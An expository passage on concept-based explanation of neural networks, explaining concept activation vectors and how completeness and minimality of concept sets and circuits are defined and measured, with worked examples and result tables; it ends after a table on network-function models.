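# Completeness and minimality of concept sets for explaining neural networks

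## Concepts, concept vectors and sets of them

Concept-based explanation describes what a trained neural network computes in terms of concepts, which are properties of inputs that people can name and recognise, such as "striped", "wheel" or "negative wording". A network that classifies photographs takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each class. In between, it computes long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. A concept-based explanation links those numbers to concepts, so an engineer can explain why a photo was classified as "zebra" by pointing to stripes. Older methods would have highlighted the pixels that mattered most.

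That difference shows up when people use the explanations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained classifiers on captioned pictures (a cab with the word "cab" at the bottom, for instance), so that some classifiers depended on the object and others on the caption. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reports that 50 people then had to identify which of the two a classifier depended on. It says that 52% were right when given heat maps over the pixels, about the rate expected from guessing, and that people were almost always right when given concept-based scores.

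A single concept rarely explains much, so an explanation needs a set of them. Ideally the set is complete (its concepts are enough to recover what the model does) and minimal (none of them is superfluous). Both requirements raise difficulties, and understanding these requires knowing how a network represents concepts.

### Splitting the network in two

A network f can be split at a chosen layer so that f(x) = h(Φ(x)) for an input x. Here Φ is everything up to and including that layer, and h is everything after it. The vector Φ(x) is the layer's activation for x.

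Some layers produce separate outputs for different positions in the input. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of VGG-16, a standard image classifier. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, its fifth convolutional layer produces a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position, and each position corresponds to a patch of 164 by 164 pixels. So one can ask whether a concept is present in a patch, as well as in the whole image.

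Each concept set is specific to a particular layer, and the choice of layer is a matter of judgement. Yeh and colleagues start at the layer closest to the output, because later layers carry more abstract concepts, and work backwards until they reach one that suits the user. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points to evidence that networks spread some concepts over several consecutive layers. If so, a set for one layer may capture those concepts only partially.

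### From examples to a vector

The standard recipe comes from Kim and colleagues. To get a vector for "striped", collect photos of striped things and a second pile of random photos. The piles can be small: some of their experiments used 30 images from a search engine. Run both piles through Φ. Then fit a linear classifier to the activations, that is, look for a vector c and an offset b that minimise

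Σⱼ L(yⱼ, Φ(xⱼ)·c + b)

where yⱼ is 1 for a striped photo and 0 for a random one, and L is a loss that grows as the classifier gets photo j more wrong. The points where Φ(x)·c + b = 0 form a flat boundary between the piles, called a hyperplane. The vector c stands at right angles to that boundary and points to the striped side. Scaled to length one, it is the concept vector, or concept activation vector (CAV).

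The concept score of a new input is the inner product of its activation with c, calculated by multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding the results. In a layer of two numbers, with c = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) has a score of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and (1, −1) has a score of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Yeh and colleagues set scores below a threshold to zero because they take a low score to mean only that the concept is absent.

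*FastCAV* (2025) reduces computation by skipping the classifier and using the direction from the mean of all activations to the mean activation of the concept examples as the concept vector.

Kim and colleagues point out that even a random set of photos yields a vector, so finding one proves little by itself. To guard against this, they measure the fraction of, say, zebra photos for which moving the activation slightly along c raises the output for "zebra". They refit the vector many times, typically 500, against different random photos, and keep the concept only if that fraction consistently differs from one half.

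Separating the training examples well does not show that a concept vector captures a meaningful concept. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), a linear classifier separated the training samples without error for all 148 tested concepts. The layer had far more dimensions than there were samples, and a hyperplane in d dimensions can separate any d + 1 points in general position, however they are labelled. The classifier would probably have separated the training samples for nonsense concepts too.

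Räz argues that a set of examples underdetermines the concept. For example, a region that people label "airplane" also shows a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and the network may respond to the tube. The problem is worse when the concept's labels correlate with other properties of the images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that the fitted vector then mixes the directions of several concepts, and recommends drawing all the examples from one class. To fit a vector for a watermark, one would compare zebra photos with the watermark to zebra photos without it.

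### Labelled and discovered sets

Everything so far assumes that somebody chose the concept and supplied the examples. A set built this way is a labelled concept set, and researchers call the setting supervised. The alternative, called the unsupervised setting, is to extract directions from the activations without labels and name them afterwards. This gives a discovered concept set.

Yeh and colleagues used an optimiser to search for 70 concept directions in a classifier of 50 animal species. The objective favoured directions whose concept scores let h recover the right class. It also favoured directions that each lay close to some group of image patches and away from the other directions. After removing near-duplicates, they had 53 directions, which they interpreted by looking at the closest patches. The patches for one direction showed grass, and this direction mattered for squirrels, rabbits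 and bobcats, which all tend to stand in grass. A person listing concepts for an animal classifier would probably write down stripes, hooves, ears and fur, but could easily leave out grass because it is not part of any animal.

For text, Yeh and colleagues used a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They extracted four directions from ten-word snippets, rather than fitting a vector to phrases labelled as having or lacking negative wording. Among the 500 snippets closest to the first direction, the word "worst" occurs 168 times, and "awful" and "waste" are also common, so "harsh criticism" is a fair name. Common words for the fourth include "excellent", "perfectly" and "hilarious". The third is harder to name because its common words include "movies", "like", "see", "love" and "character". Yeh and colleagues suggested only that it seems to be about the plot.

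They also appended snippets from each direction to the test reviews. The average score for "positive" was 0.516 before the additions. It fell to 0.103 and 0.364 with snippets from the two negative directions, and rose to 0.594 and 0.678 with snippets from the other two. These changes fit the directions' names, but any working review classifier would give a text a lower score after a few phrases like "awful in my opinion" were added, regardless of which directions someone had found in the classifier.

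Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) write in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that unsupervised methods achieve completeness by design but may return concepts nobody can interpret, and that people still have to name the results by hand. The same is true of sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from the activations. The concepts in a labelled set already have names, but the set may be incomplete, since people can add only the concepts they think of. Räz applies the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "best of a bad lot" argument to such sets. A method that matches parts of a network against a fixed list of concepts can only return the best match on the list, and even that match may be poor.

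### Span, basis and right angles

Because concepts are represented as vectors, some problems with sets of concepts are ordinary linear algebra problems. Three vectors in a plane are enough to show this: u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and w = (1, 1).

The span of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted sums. The vector u alone spans a line, while u and v together span the plane. For example, the point (2, 3) is 2u + 3v. The vectors u and w also span the plane, and with them the same point is −u + 3w. A set that spans a space is called a generating set for that space.

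All three vectors together also generate the plane, but one is redundant because w = u + v. A set is linearly dependent if some member is a weighted sum of the others, and linearly independent if none is. A linearly independent generating set is called a basis. Removing any one of the three vectors leaves a pair that still generates the plane, so the set contains three different bases. Every basis of the plane has two members, but there is no algebraic reason to prefer one pair over another.

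Two vectors are orthogonal if they are at right angles, or equivalently if their inner product is zero. Here u and v are orthogonal, while u and w are 45 degrees apart. The usual measure of how closely two vectors' directions match is cosine similarity, their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. For u and w it is about 0.71.

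When two concept vectors are less than 90° apart, a high score for one concept may come from the other. For example, the score of (2, 3) on u is 2. In the basis of u and v, the weight on u is also 2. In the basis of u and w, the weight on u is −1, but the score on u is still 2.

Real layers have hundreds of dimensions or more. In a layer with 512 dimensions, 50 concept vectors span a subspace of at most 50 dimensions, so an activation will usually have a part, called a residual, that no weighted sum of the concept vectors can represent.

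### Three ways of not being independent

People in this field often say that concepts "are not independent", and they can mean three different things by it.

They may mean that the vectors are linearly dependent, like u, v and w. Vectors fitted from noisy examples are hardly ever exactly dependent when there are fewer vectors than dimensions, though they can come close.

They may mean only that the vectors are not orthogonal, which is a much weaker claim than linear dependence. Nonzero vectors that are all at right angles to each other are always linearly independent, but u and w are also linearly independent, and the angle between them is 45 degrees. Kim and colleagues found that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often give vectors that are far from orthogonal, and they regarded this as natural.

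Or they may mean that the concepts are statistically dependent, which means that knowing one is present changes the probability of the other. This dependence is a property of the inputs and exists whether or not a network has been trained on them.

The second and third are easy to confuse because one often produces the other. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) fitted vectors for the 40 attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Beards and neckties both appear mostly in photos of men, and their vectors were similar. The vectors for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" were also similar. "Mustache" and "makeup", which rarely occur together, had vectors pointing in opposing directions.

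But concepts that often occur together can still have orthogonal vectors. Erogullari and colleagues added a penalty to the fitting for every pair of vectors that was not at right angles. Within 300 rounds of training, the vectors were orthogonal or very nearly so, and they still separated images with a concept from images without it almost as well as before. (They warn that too large a penalty would probably give random orthogonal directions that no longer represent concepts.) Beards and neckties still appeared together in the photos as often as before, so orthogonal concept vectors are no evidence that the concepts are statistically independent. Non-orthogonal vectors also don't show that the network itself mixes the two concepts, since a different fitting rule can make the vectors orthogonal with little loss of accuracy.

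### Who needs such a set, and where it gets stuck

One group is safety assessors. Schwalbe (2022), in the review *Concept Embedding Analysis*, notes that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, counts manual inspection of algorithms as an important safeguard. Nobody can inspect a neural network by reading its weights. With concept vectors, an assessor can at least check whether the network is consistent with common knowledge, such as that eyes usually belong to an object that can move. If a concept is missing from the set, the network may pass every check even though its decisions depend on that concept. Superfluous concepts do less harm, but each one takes time to label and inspect.

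In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) aimed to replace part of a network with rules that people can read. They studied networks that tell proper faces from scrambled ones, in which eyes, nose and mouth have swapped places. They fitted concept vectors for eyes, mouth and nose, used them to locate those parts in 100 images, and worked out which parts lay above or to the left of others. They then ran inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover the positive examples and avoid the negative ones. For VGG-16, the resulting rule was roughly that an image is a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and some further part above the nose. Across the three networks, the rules gave the same classification as the original network on between 99.05% and 99.75% of the test images.

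The task made this high agreement easy to reach. The experimenters had built the images so that only the arrangement of those parts separated the classes, so they knew in advance which concepts would suffice. Rabold and colleagues admit that they did not consider completeness, and that their concepts might not match the features the network uses. They suggest starting from a much larger pool of concepts and letting the rule search discard the irrelevant ones. They also assume that the best agreement needs the minimal complete subset, and they expect minimality to help make the solution unique.

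Two years after the experiment, Schwalbe was less hopeful about uniqueness, and listed completeness and minimality among the open challenges in a review. In the supervised setting, it is unclear how to reach completeness because nobody knows "what concepts are still missing". Minimality is hard because neither the concepts nor their vectors are independent, so there is more than one way to choose a generating set. In 2024, Lee and colleagues, including Schwalbe, still called choosing a complete set a "well-known challenge".

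The entry leaves open whether the concepts are linearly dependent or tend to occur together. Linear dependence is the reason u, v and w contain three bases, and one can check for it from the vectors alone, whereas co-occurrence depends on the data. If nearly every beard in the photos comes with a necktie, a set containing only "necktie" may predict the network's output about as well as one containing only "beard", whatever the angle between the two vectors.

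## What complete and minimal mean for a concept set

Whether a concept set is complete depends on what the concept scores should recover, for which inputs, how accurately, and by what kind of calculation. Until these are specified, we can't tell whether "necktie" alone is a complete set for a portrait classifier. Minimality depends on the same choices, because a concept is unnecessary only if the set remains complete without it.

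### Four choices

The target is what a concept set has to recover. Yeh and colleagues introduce completeness as recovering the model's prediction, but their formula counts how often the recovered class matches the true label. The prediction and the label differ wherever the model is wrong. For example, a classifier and a concept set's scores might each give the right label for 90% of photos. If their errors fall on different photos, they disagree on 20% of the photos, and the set reproduces none of the classifier's mistakes. An assessor looking for those mistakes would learn nothing about them from this set, even though it is as accurate as the classifier.

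For this reason, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true labels with the model's own outputs. In its example of a model that decides on loans, whether an applicant later repaid the loan is irrelevant to how much the applicant's profession influences the model's decision.

Completeness can also require explaining more than the output. If the target is the activation, the set must leave almost no residual, which is stricter because the output may depend on only a small part of the activation. If the target is the internal computation, the concepts must correspond to steps the network performs, and correct predictions alone cannot establish that.

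Whether a concept set is complete or minimal can depend on which examples are tested, even when the model and the target stay the same. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studies when an input to a system can be dropped without changing any of the system's decisions. The inputs are things like sensors and form fields, but the definitions also apply to concepts if each concept score is treated as an input. In one test, a digit classifier read images divided into 16 blocks, each with one of four values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction on 510 held-out images, but the smallest set that was sufficient for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible combinations of values had fifteen. Four of the five blocks that seemed irrelevant on the held-out images were needed when all combinations were considered.

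Whether a direction's name is accurate can also depend on the inputs. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat concepts as regions of activation space. They point out that a sparse autoencoder unit may separate a concept from everything else in the observed data and still respond to large regions where no data has appeared yet.

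Whether a concept set is complete also depends on how much error is tolerated. The face rules of Rabold and colleagues gave a different output from their three networks on up to 0.95% of test images. Facial parts and their positions are therefore complete for all three networks at a tolerance of 1%, but not for at least one of them at 0.5%. The error rate also doesn't show which inputs the errors fall on. They could be scattered at random, or they could be every photo of some rare kind.

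The last choice is the readout, the function that turns concept scores back into the target. Yeh and colleagues use a small network g to map the scores to an activation, then apply h, the rest of the original model. They prefer this to training a new network on the scores, partly because it keeps the model's own architecture and parameters in the measurement. But if g can be any function, it can send each combination of scores to whatever activation makes h output the desired class, so using h does little to restrict the readout.

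With no limit on the readout, a single random direction is usually complete on a finite test set. The direction almost certainly gives each input a different score, so a lookup table from scores to outputs reproduces the model perfectly on that set, but it would fail on new inputs.

### Sufficient statistics

The formal idea behind completeness is sufficiency, a concept from statistics. A statistic is any quantity computed from data, and it is sufficient for a question if the rest of the data adds nothing to the answer once the statistic is known. For estimating a coin's bias from 100 tosses, the number of heads is sufficient, and the order in which they came up is irrelevant. Yeh and colleagues want concept scores to be sufficient for predicting the model's output, so that nothing else in the activation would help.

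A trained classifier normally gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, which makes the condition simpler. Let v_S(x) be the scores of the concepts in set S for input x, and let t(x) be the target. The scores are sufficient exactly when

v_S(x) = v_S(x′) implies t(x) = t(x′)

for all inputs x and x′ under consideration. This is also Simas's definition. If the condition holds, one can build a readout by giving each combination of scores the target that always goes with it. If it fails, two inputs have the same scores and different targets, and no readout can be right about both.

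A single pair of inputs can refute a claim of completeness, but confirming the claim requires ruling out every such pair. Simas proves that this is hard in general. For systems described by compact logic circuits with yes-or-no inputs, even checking whether one input can be removed is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

Real-valued scores are hardly ever exactly equal, so the condition is nearly empty for them, as the random direction showed. A usable definition has to include all four choices. A set S is complete for target t on the input distribution D, with tolerance ε and a permitted family of readouts R, if some r in R satisfies

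P[r(v_S(x)) ≠ t(x)] ≤ ε

when x is drawn from D. For a target made of continuous numbers, such as an activation, one would replace the probability of a mismatch with an average distance.

### Fewest members or shortest description

Suppose a model's inputs have three yes-or-no properties a, b and c, where a = b XOR c, so a is present when exactly one of b and c is. The model's output equals a. Then {a} is complete, and so is {b, c}, because b and c determine a. Suppose also that b and c are independent and each is present half the time. Then neither b nor c alone predicts the output better than a coin toss. Neither {a} nor {b, c} can lose a member and stay complete, so both are inclusion-minimal, but only {a} is minimum-size. The set {a, b} is also complete, but it is not minimal in either sense because it stays complete without b.

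Whether {b, c} is complete depends on the readout. A linear readout of b and c gets at most three of the four combinations right, so someone who permits only linear readouts and a small tolerance would call {b, c} incomplete.

Which sets are complete also depends on which inputs occur. Three yes-or-no properties have eight possible combinations, but only four occur here. Simas proves that if every combination occurs, there is exactly one inclusion-minimal complete set, and it contains the properties that can change the response when they alone change. If a could vary independently of b and c, the output would still follow a, so {b, c} would no longer be complete.

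Schwalbe describes the task as picking a "generating set of concepts", which is a slightly misleading comparison. In linear algebra, an inclusion-minimal generating set is a basis, and all bases of a space have the same size, so every inclusion-minimal set is also minimum-size. A complete concept set has to recover only the target, which may need much less than the whole space, so inclusion-minimal sets can differ in size. For example, if the target is the score on w, with the vectors u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and w = (1, 1) from before, then {w} and {u, v} are both complete, and neither can lose a member and stay complete, even with a linear readout.

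Counting the concepts in a set treats them all as equally easy to state. The alternative is to look for the shortest total description, including the description of each concept. This is the minimum description length principle, which *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies to explanations from sparse autoencoders.

As a rough example, suppose a vocabulary has 1,024 words, so picking one word takes 10 bits. Naming b and c takes 20 bits, and picking XOR from the 16 possible rules for two yes-or-no properties takes 4 more, for a total of 24. If the vocabulary has a word for a, then {a} takes 12 bits, 10 for the word and 2 to pick one of the four rules for a single property. If it has no such word, we have to define a as "b or c but not both", which brings the total for {a} to 24 + 2 = 26 bits. The smaller set then has the longer description.

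Description length therefore depends on the vocabulary and on what is counted. If the description must include the scores for every input, a needs one bit per input while b and c need two, so {a} again has the shorter description once there are at least three inputs.

### Complete sets that explain nothing

Completeness is easy to achieve if the concepts don't have to be understandable. One can take each axis of the layer as a concept vector. Each score is then one of the numbers in the activation, so the scores together are the activation, and h computes the output from them exactly. A layer of 512 numbers therefore gives a complete set of 512 "concepts". Any other basis of the space, even a random one, is also complete.

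The output layer provides a shorter set. A typical classifier calculates a raw score wₖ·Φ(x) + bₖ for each class k from the last hidden activation Φ(x), then converts these scores to probabilities. The class weight vectors wₖ are therefore complete for the last hidden layer. For the classifier of 50 animal species, they would give 50 concepts, such as "squirrel" and "rabbit", and using the "squirrel" concept to explain why a photo was classified as a squirrel would only restate the prediction.

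Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, can give even shorter sets. With a linear readout, the first m components reconstruct the activations with the smallest squared error possible for any m directions. Yeh and colleagues prove in an appendix that these components also maximise a squared-error version of the completeness score, under assumptions they call extremely stringent. The model must give the right class a probability of 1 for every example, the layer must treat each input as a whole, the readout must be linear, and h must preserve distances. Because h preserves distances, the error in the output equals the error in the activations, so the same directions minimise both.

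Real networks don't preserve distances, and a small change in an activation can change the output a lot. Even where the result holds, the components may not mean anything to a person, because the method selects them only by how much they vary.

In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) show what can be guaranteed if concepts don't have to be recognisable to people. They count whatever activates a neuron as a concept. For a single image, they look for a set of neurons in the second-to-last layer that guarantees the predicted class, which is a far stronger condition than agreement on a test set. To check a candidate set of neurons, they keep those neurons at their values for the image, set every other neuron to the value between 0 and 1 that most helps a rival class, and confirm that the predicted class still wins against each rival.

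The search starts with all the neurons in the layer and discards them one by one until it can remove no more. The result is inclusion-minimal, but it depends on the order of removal and may not be the smallest possible set. The paper's printed definition is weaker, since it requires only that at least one neuron be indispensable. The guarantee holds only for neurons with bounded values, which many modern networks lack. A heat map shows which parts of the image the chosen neurons respond to, but the viewer still has to guess what the neurons stand for.

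The hard part is finding a complete set that people can also understand. No formula measures how understandable a set is, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a set can score very high on completeness without making sense to anyone. They suggest that the model may then be relying on concepts that are hard to explain.

### Tests that remove parts

Concept scores can be enough to recover the target even when the model doesn't need the concepts. Feng and colleagues make this distinction by linking completeness to sufficiency, and the sensitivity measure of Kim and colleagues to necessity. For example, an image must show a member of the cat family to show a Persian cat, so the first is necessary for the second, and the second is sufficient for the first. But Feng and colleagues measure both properties as averages over data, so two concepts that always occur together get the same values even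 if the model ignores one of them. Finding out which one the model uses requires intervening on the model.

Researchers who study circuits routinely check whether anything is missing or superfluous, as one can with a concept set. A circuit is a part of a network that they think produces some behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, works out who receives something. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this ability to 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text.

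To test the circuit, they knocked out all the other heads by replacing each one's output with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names. Their measure F is the average amount by which the model's raw output score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one. F was 3.56 for the full model M, and the circuit C alone achieved 87% of that.

This is a sufficiency test, and Wang and colleagues explain why it can miss something. Imagine a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, that gives the right answer if either of them works. C₁ alone reproduces the model's behaviour, but an explanation that mentions only C₁ leaves out half of the mechanism. Their completeness criterion therefore compares the circuit and the model after the same damage to both. For every subset K of C, the difference

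|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where the backslash means "without". Take C₁ as the proposed circuit and remove all of it. Nothing is left of the circuit, while the model carries on with C₂, so the difference is large.

GPT-2 small does have backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the margin fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They included these backup heads in the circuit, but it still failed the hardest version of the test. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so they tried a sample. Random subsets gave small differences, and on those results alone the circuit would have seemed complete. Groups of heads with the same function also gave small differences. But a greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to make the difference as large as possible, found subsets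 with differences of up to 3.09.

For minimality, they require that each head v matter in at least one situation. There must be some set K of other heads such that

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. Every head in the circuit changed the margin by at least 1% of the full model's margin, which is a low bar.

The two identical circuits together pass this test, since C₁ matters once C₂ is gone. They are not minimal by the sufficiency definition, because either one can be removed without loss. The same conflict can arise with concepts. Suppose a classifier outputs "zebra" if it finds stripes or an upright mane, and in the test photos every zebra has both and no other animal has either. "Striped" alone is then complete for the outputs, and "upright mane" is superfluous. But if an engineer edited the network to ignore stripes, it would still recognise zebras by their manes.

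*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to how researchers search for circuits. The usual method starts with a normal run and corrupts one connection at a time to see whether the output changes. If two connections feed an OR, corrupting one has no effect because the other still works. The reverse method starts with a corrupted run and restores one connection at a time. It finds both branches of an OR but misses connections that feed an AND, because restoring only one of them has no effect.

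They test completeness by removing the whole circuit from the model and checking that the ability disappears. This takes one comparison instead of millions, but an incomplete circuit can still pass, because removing one branch of an AND disables it even if the circuit lacks the other branch. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two search methods. On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the circuits from the combined search did more damage than removing circuits of the same size from the usual search. When run without the rest of the model, the two kinds of circuit reproduced its behavior about equally well, so a sufficiency test would not have shown which kind was missing something.

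Published circuits do not always pass such tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) describes three strict tests: the circuit alone must match the model, removing it must eliminate the ability, and it must contain no redundant connections. Of four circuits from trained models, one that continues repeated patterns passed two of the three tests. Some later work uses a weaker standard for minimality. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures it as the share of the model's connections that the circuit contains, which does not show whether any connection in the circuit is redundant.

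The choice of inputs matters for circuits as well. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found on one wording of the Mary-and-John task got different scores on other wordings. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a program that proves properties of networks to study image classifiers on four datasets. When they selected circuits by testing sample images, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits stayed within the tolerance for all small changes to those images. When each step of the selection had to pass a check by the program, all the circuits stayed within the tolerance, and they were only slightly larger. But finding one took 3 to 50 minutes on average, instead of less than a second.

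Hadad and colleagues also show that checking parts one at a time can make a circuit look minimal when it isn't. Suppose a circuit combines three parts by XOR, where the first computes x₂ and the other two both compute x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel out, so the output is x₂. Removing any single part changes the output, but removing both copies of x₁ does not. This cannot happen if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, a property they call monotonicity. Concept sets have this property under the sufficiency definition if the readout can ignore scores and is refitted after each removal, because an extra score never takes information away. Checking one concept at a time is then enough to show that a set is inclusion-minimal, but not that it has the minimum size.

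Removal tests are harder to apply to concept vectors than to attention heads, which are separate components. A concept can be removed by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along its vector, but this also changes the score of any other concept whose vector is not at right angles to it. For example, removing w = (1, 1) from the activation (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which lowers the score on u = (1, 0) from 1 to 0.5. If the model's output then changes, either concept may be the cause.

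## Measuring completeness

Several published scores measure completeness. One measures how well the concept scores predict the right class. Another measures how much of a class's output weights lies in the span of the concept vectors, and a third measures how much of the variation in the activations lies in that span. All of them put a useless set near 0 and a perfect one at 1, or 100%, but they aren't interchangeable, because the same set can get 98% on one and 0 on another.

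### Recovering the predictions

The score that Yeh and colleagues proposed uses the readout from the previous section: a trained network g turns the concept scores into an activation, and h turns that into a class. One then counts how often this class matches the true label on held-out inputs, and rescales the result:

η = (A_S − A₀) / (A_f − A₀)

A_S is the highest accuracy any g can achieve from the concept scores, A_f is the accuracy of the model f, and A₀ is the accuracy of random guessing. A set that does no better than guessing scores 0, and one that matches the model's accuracy scores 1.

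For the film reviews, Yeh and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.97 with only four concepts. The model classified about 90% of the 12,500 test reviews correctly, and guessing gives 50%, so A_S is 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or about 89%. Replacing the activation with the concept scores therefore lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

The method scores every part of an input (here, every ten-word snippet) separately for each of the four concepts, and g receives all those scores in order. For a review with 100 snippets, g gets 400 numbers, so it can use where harsh criticism appears and how often. An explanation that only lists the four concept names leaves this out.

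In the animal experiment, Yeh and colleagues trained on 26,905 images and evaluated on 2,965. The Inception-V3 image classifier was right on about 90% of images, while guessing among 50 species would be right on about 2%. The completeness score stayed above 0.9 across a tenfold range of strengths for the terms that favour interpretable directions. A score of 0.9 would mean an accuracy of 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.88, or about 81%, nine points below the model. For the review classifier, the same score would mean a loss of four points. Yeh and colleagues advise making the interpretability terms as strong as possible while keeping the score high, usually above 0.95.

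Nobody can find the best possible g, so A_S is computed with the g that training produced. A high A_S on held-out inputs is good evidence that the concept scores contain the information, but a low A_S is harder to interpret because a better g might exist.

The choice of A₀ also matters when some classes are much more common than others. Suppose there are two classes, one of which contains 90% of inputs, and the model is 95% accurate. Then g can produce an activation for the common class regardless of the concept scores, which gives 90% accuracy. With A₀ at 50%, an empty set of concepts would score (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 0.89. Setting A₀ to the accuracy of the best constant guess avoids this.

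### The share of a class's output weights

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, propose a completeness score that needs neither labels nor a trained g. It applies to a layer followed only by linear operations, such as averaging over image positions and then taking a weighted sum. This is typically the last hidden layer of an image classifier. A class's raw score is then w·Φ(x) + b, which depends on the activation Φ(x) only through its dot product with the weight vector w.

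One splits w into a part that lies in the span of the concept vectors and a part w⊥ at right angles to all of them. The completeness score for that class is

η_w = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

For example, let w = (3, 4) and let the only concept vector be (1, 0). Then w⊥ = (0, 4), and the score is 1 − 16/25 = 0.36. If the score is 1 for every class, then every raw class score is a weighted sum of concept scores plus a constant, so a linear readout reproduces the model exactly. Earlier layers have no single w, so Vielhaben and colleagues suggest approximating the rest of the model with a linear function around each input, but they apply the score only to the last hidden layer.

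They also allow a concept to be a subspace with many dimensions, whereas the concepts so far were single directions. They cluster the activations from a class's images and take the main directions of each cluster together as one concept. The table shows how many concepts different methods needed to reach a score of 0.5 in a ResNet50, a standard image classifier whose last hidden layer has 2,048 dimensions. The figures are averages over ten classes, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

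| Method | Concepts needed | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 |
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 |
| Principal component analysis | 146.7 | 1 | 147 |

Vielhaben and colleagues prefer sparse subspace clustering, which groups activations that lie in a common low-dimensional subspace. They point out that principal component analysis needs 30 times as many concepts. However, it needs the fewest dimensions in total. Recording an image's score on a 44-dimensional concept takes 44 numbers, and reducing them to one loses information. Vielhaben and colleagues report the dimensions as well as the number of concepts because one enormous concept could cover the whole layer. When they looked at example images, they found the broad k-means concepts difficult to tell apart.

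The score also varies a lot between models. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", it was 0.89 for an older ResNet50, 0.84 for Swin-T (a vision transformer) and 0.49 for the ResNet50 in the table, which has the same architecture as the older one but was trained with a newer procedure. Averaged over the ten classes, even 30 concepts from the newer ResNet50 scored lower than three from the older one. Vielhaben and colleagues take this as a sign that the newer model's layer has a richer structure. The difference also means that the same method could easily reach a required score of, say, 0.8 on one model but be unable to reach it on another with similar accuracy.

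The formula does not depend on the activations, so its scores can be misleading. Suppose w = (1, 1) and the first coordinate of the activation varies widely while the second hardly changes. Each coordinate on its own scores 0.5, although the first accounts for nearly all the variation in the class score.

A less obvious problem is that the completeness score can change even when a classifier's output probabilities do not. This can happen in classifiers that use softmax to turn raw scores into probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. For example, if two classes have weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the concept vector is (1, 0), both classes have a completeness score of 1. Adding (0, 3) to both weight vectors changes each input's two raw scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. But the weights are now (1, 3) and (−1, 3), and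 the completeness score drops to 0.1. Applying the formula to the difference between the two weight vectors, which is (2, 0) in both cases, would fix this.

Vielhaben and colleagues also describe a "completeness relation", a different property in which the concepts' contributions add up to the class score, apart from the constant b. Because they count the space outside the span as one more concept, this relation always holds, even for a set with η_w = 0.01. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) distinguish "attribution completeness", where the contributions add up, from "model completeness", where the concepts can reproduce the model's outputs.

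### The share of the variance

Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst (2026), in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, object that a prediction-based score can rate a set as complete even if it accounts for only a small part of the layer. Their target is the activation. They run a representative set of inputs through the model and compute the total variance of the activations, meaning their average squared distance from the mean. Then they project each activation onto the span of the concept vectors and compute the variance of the projections. The score is the ratio

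κ = Var(projected activations) / Var(activations)

They applied it to three models that run parts of computer networks. One picks the quality of streamed video, one controls how fast a sender transmits data (congestion control), and one detects attacks that flood a server with traffic. The concepts, such as "volatile network throughput" and "increasing packet loss", came from Agua, an explanation framework from 2025. Its developers had left open how much of the models' behaviour these concepts cover. Each layer had 3,096 dimensions.

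| Model | Concepts | Variance share | Average for random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video streaming | 16 | 13.33% | 0.52% |
| Congestion control | 8 | 8.65% | 0.26% |
| Attack detection | 10 | 12.67% | 0.32% |

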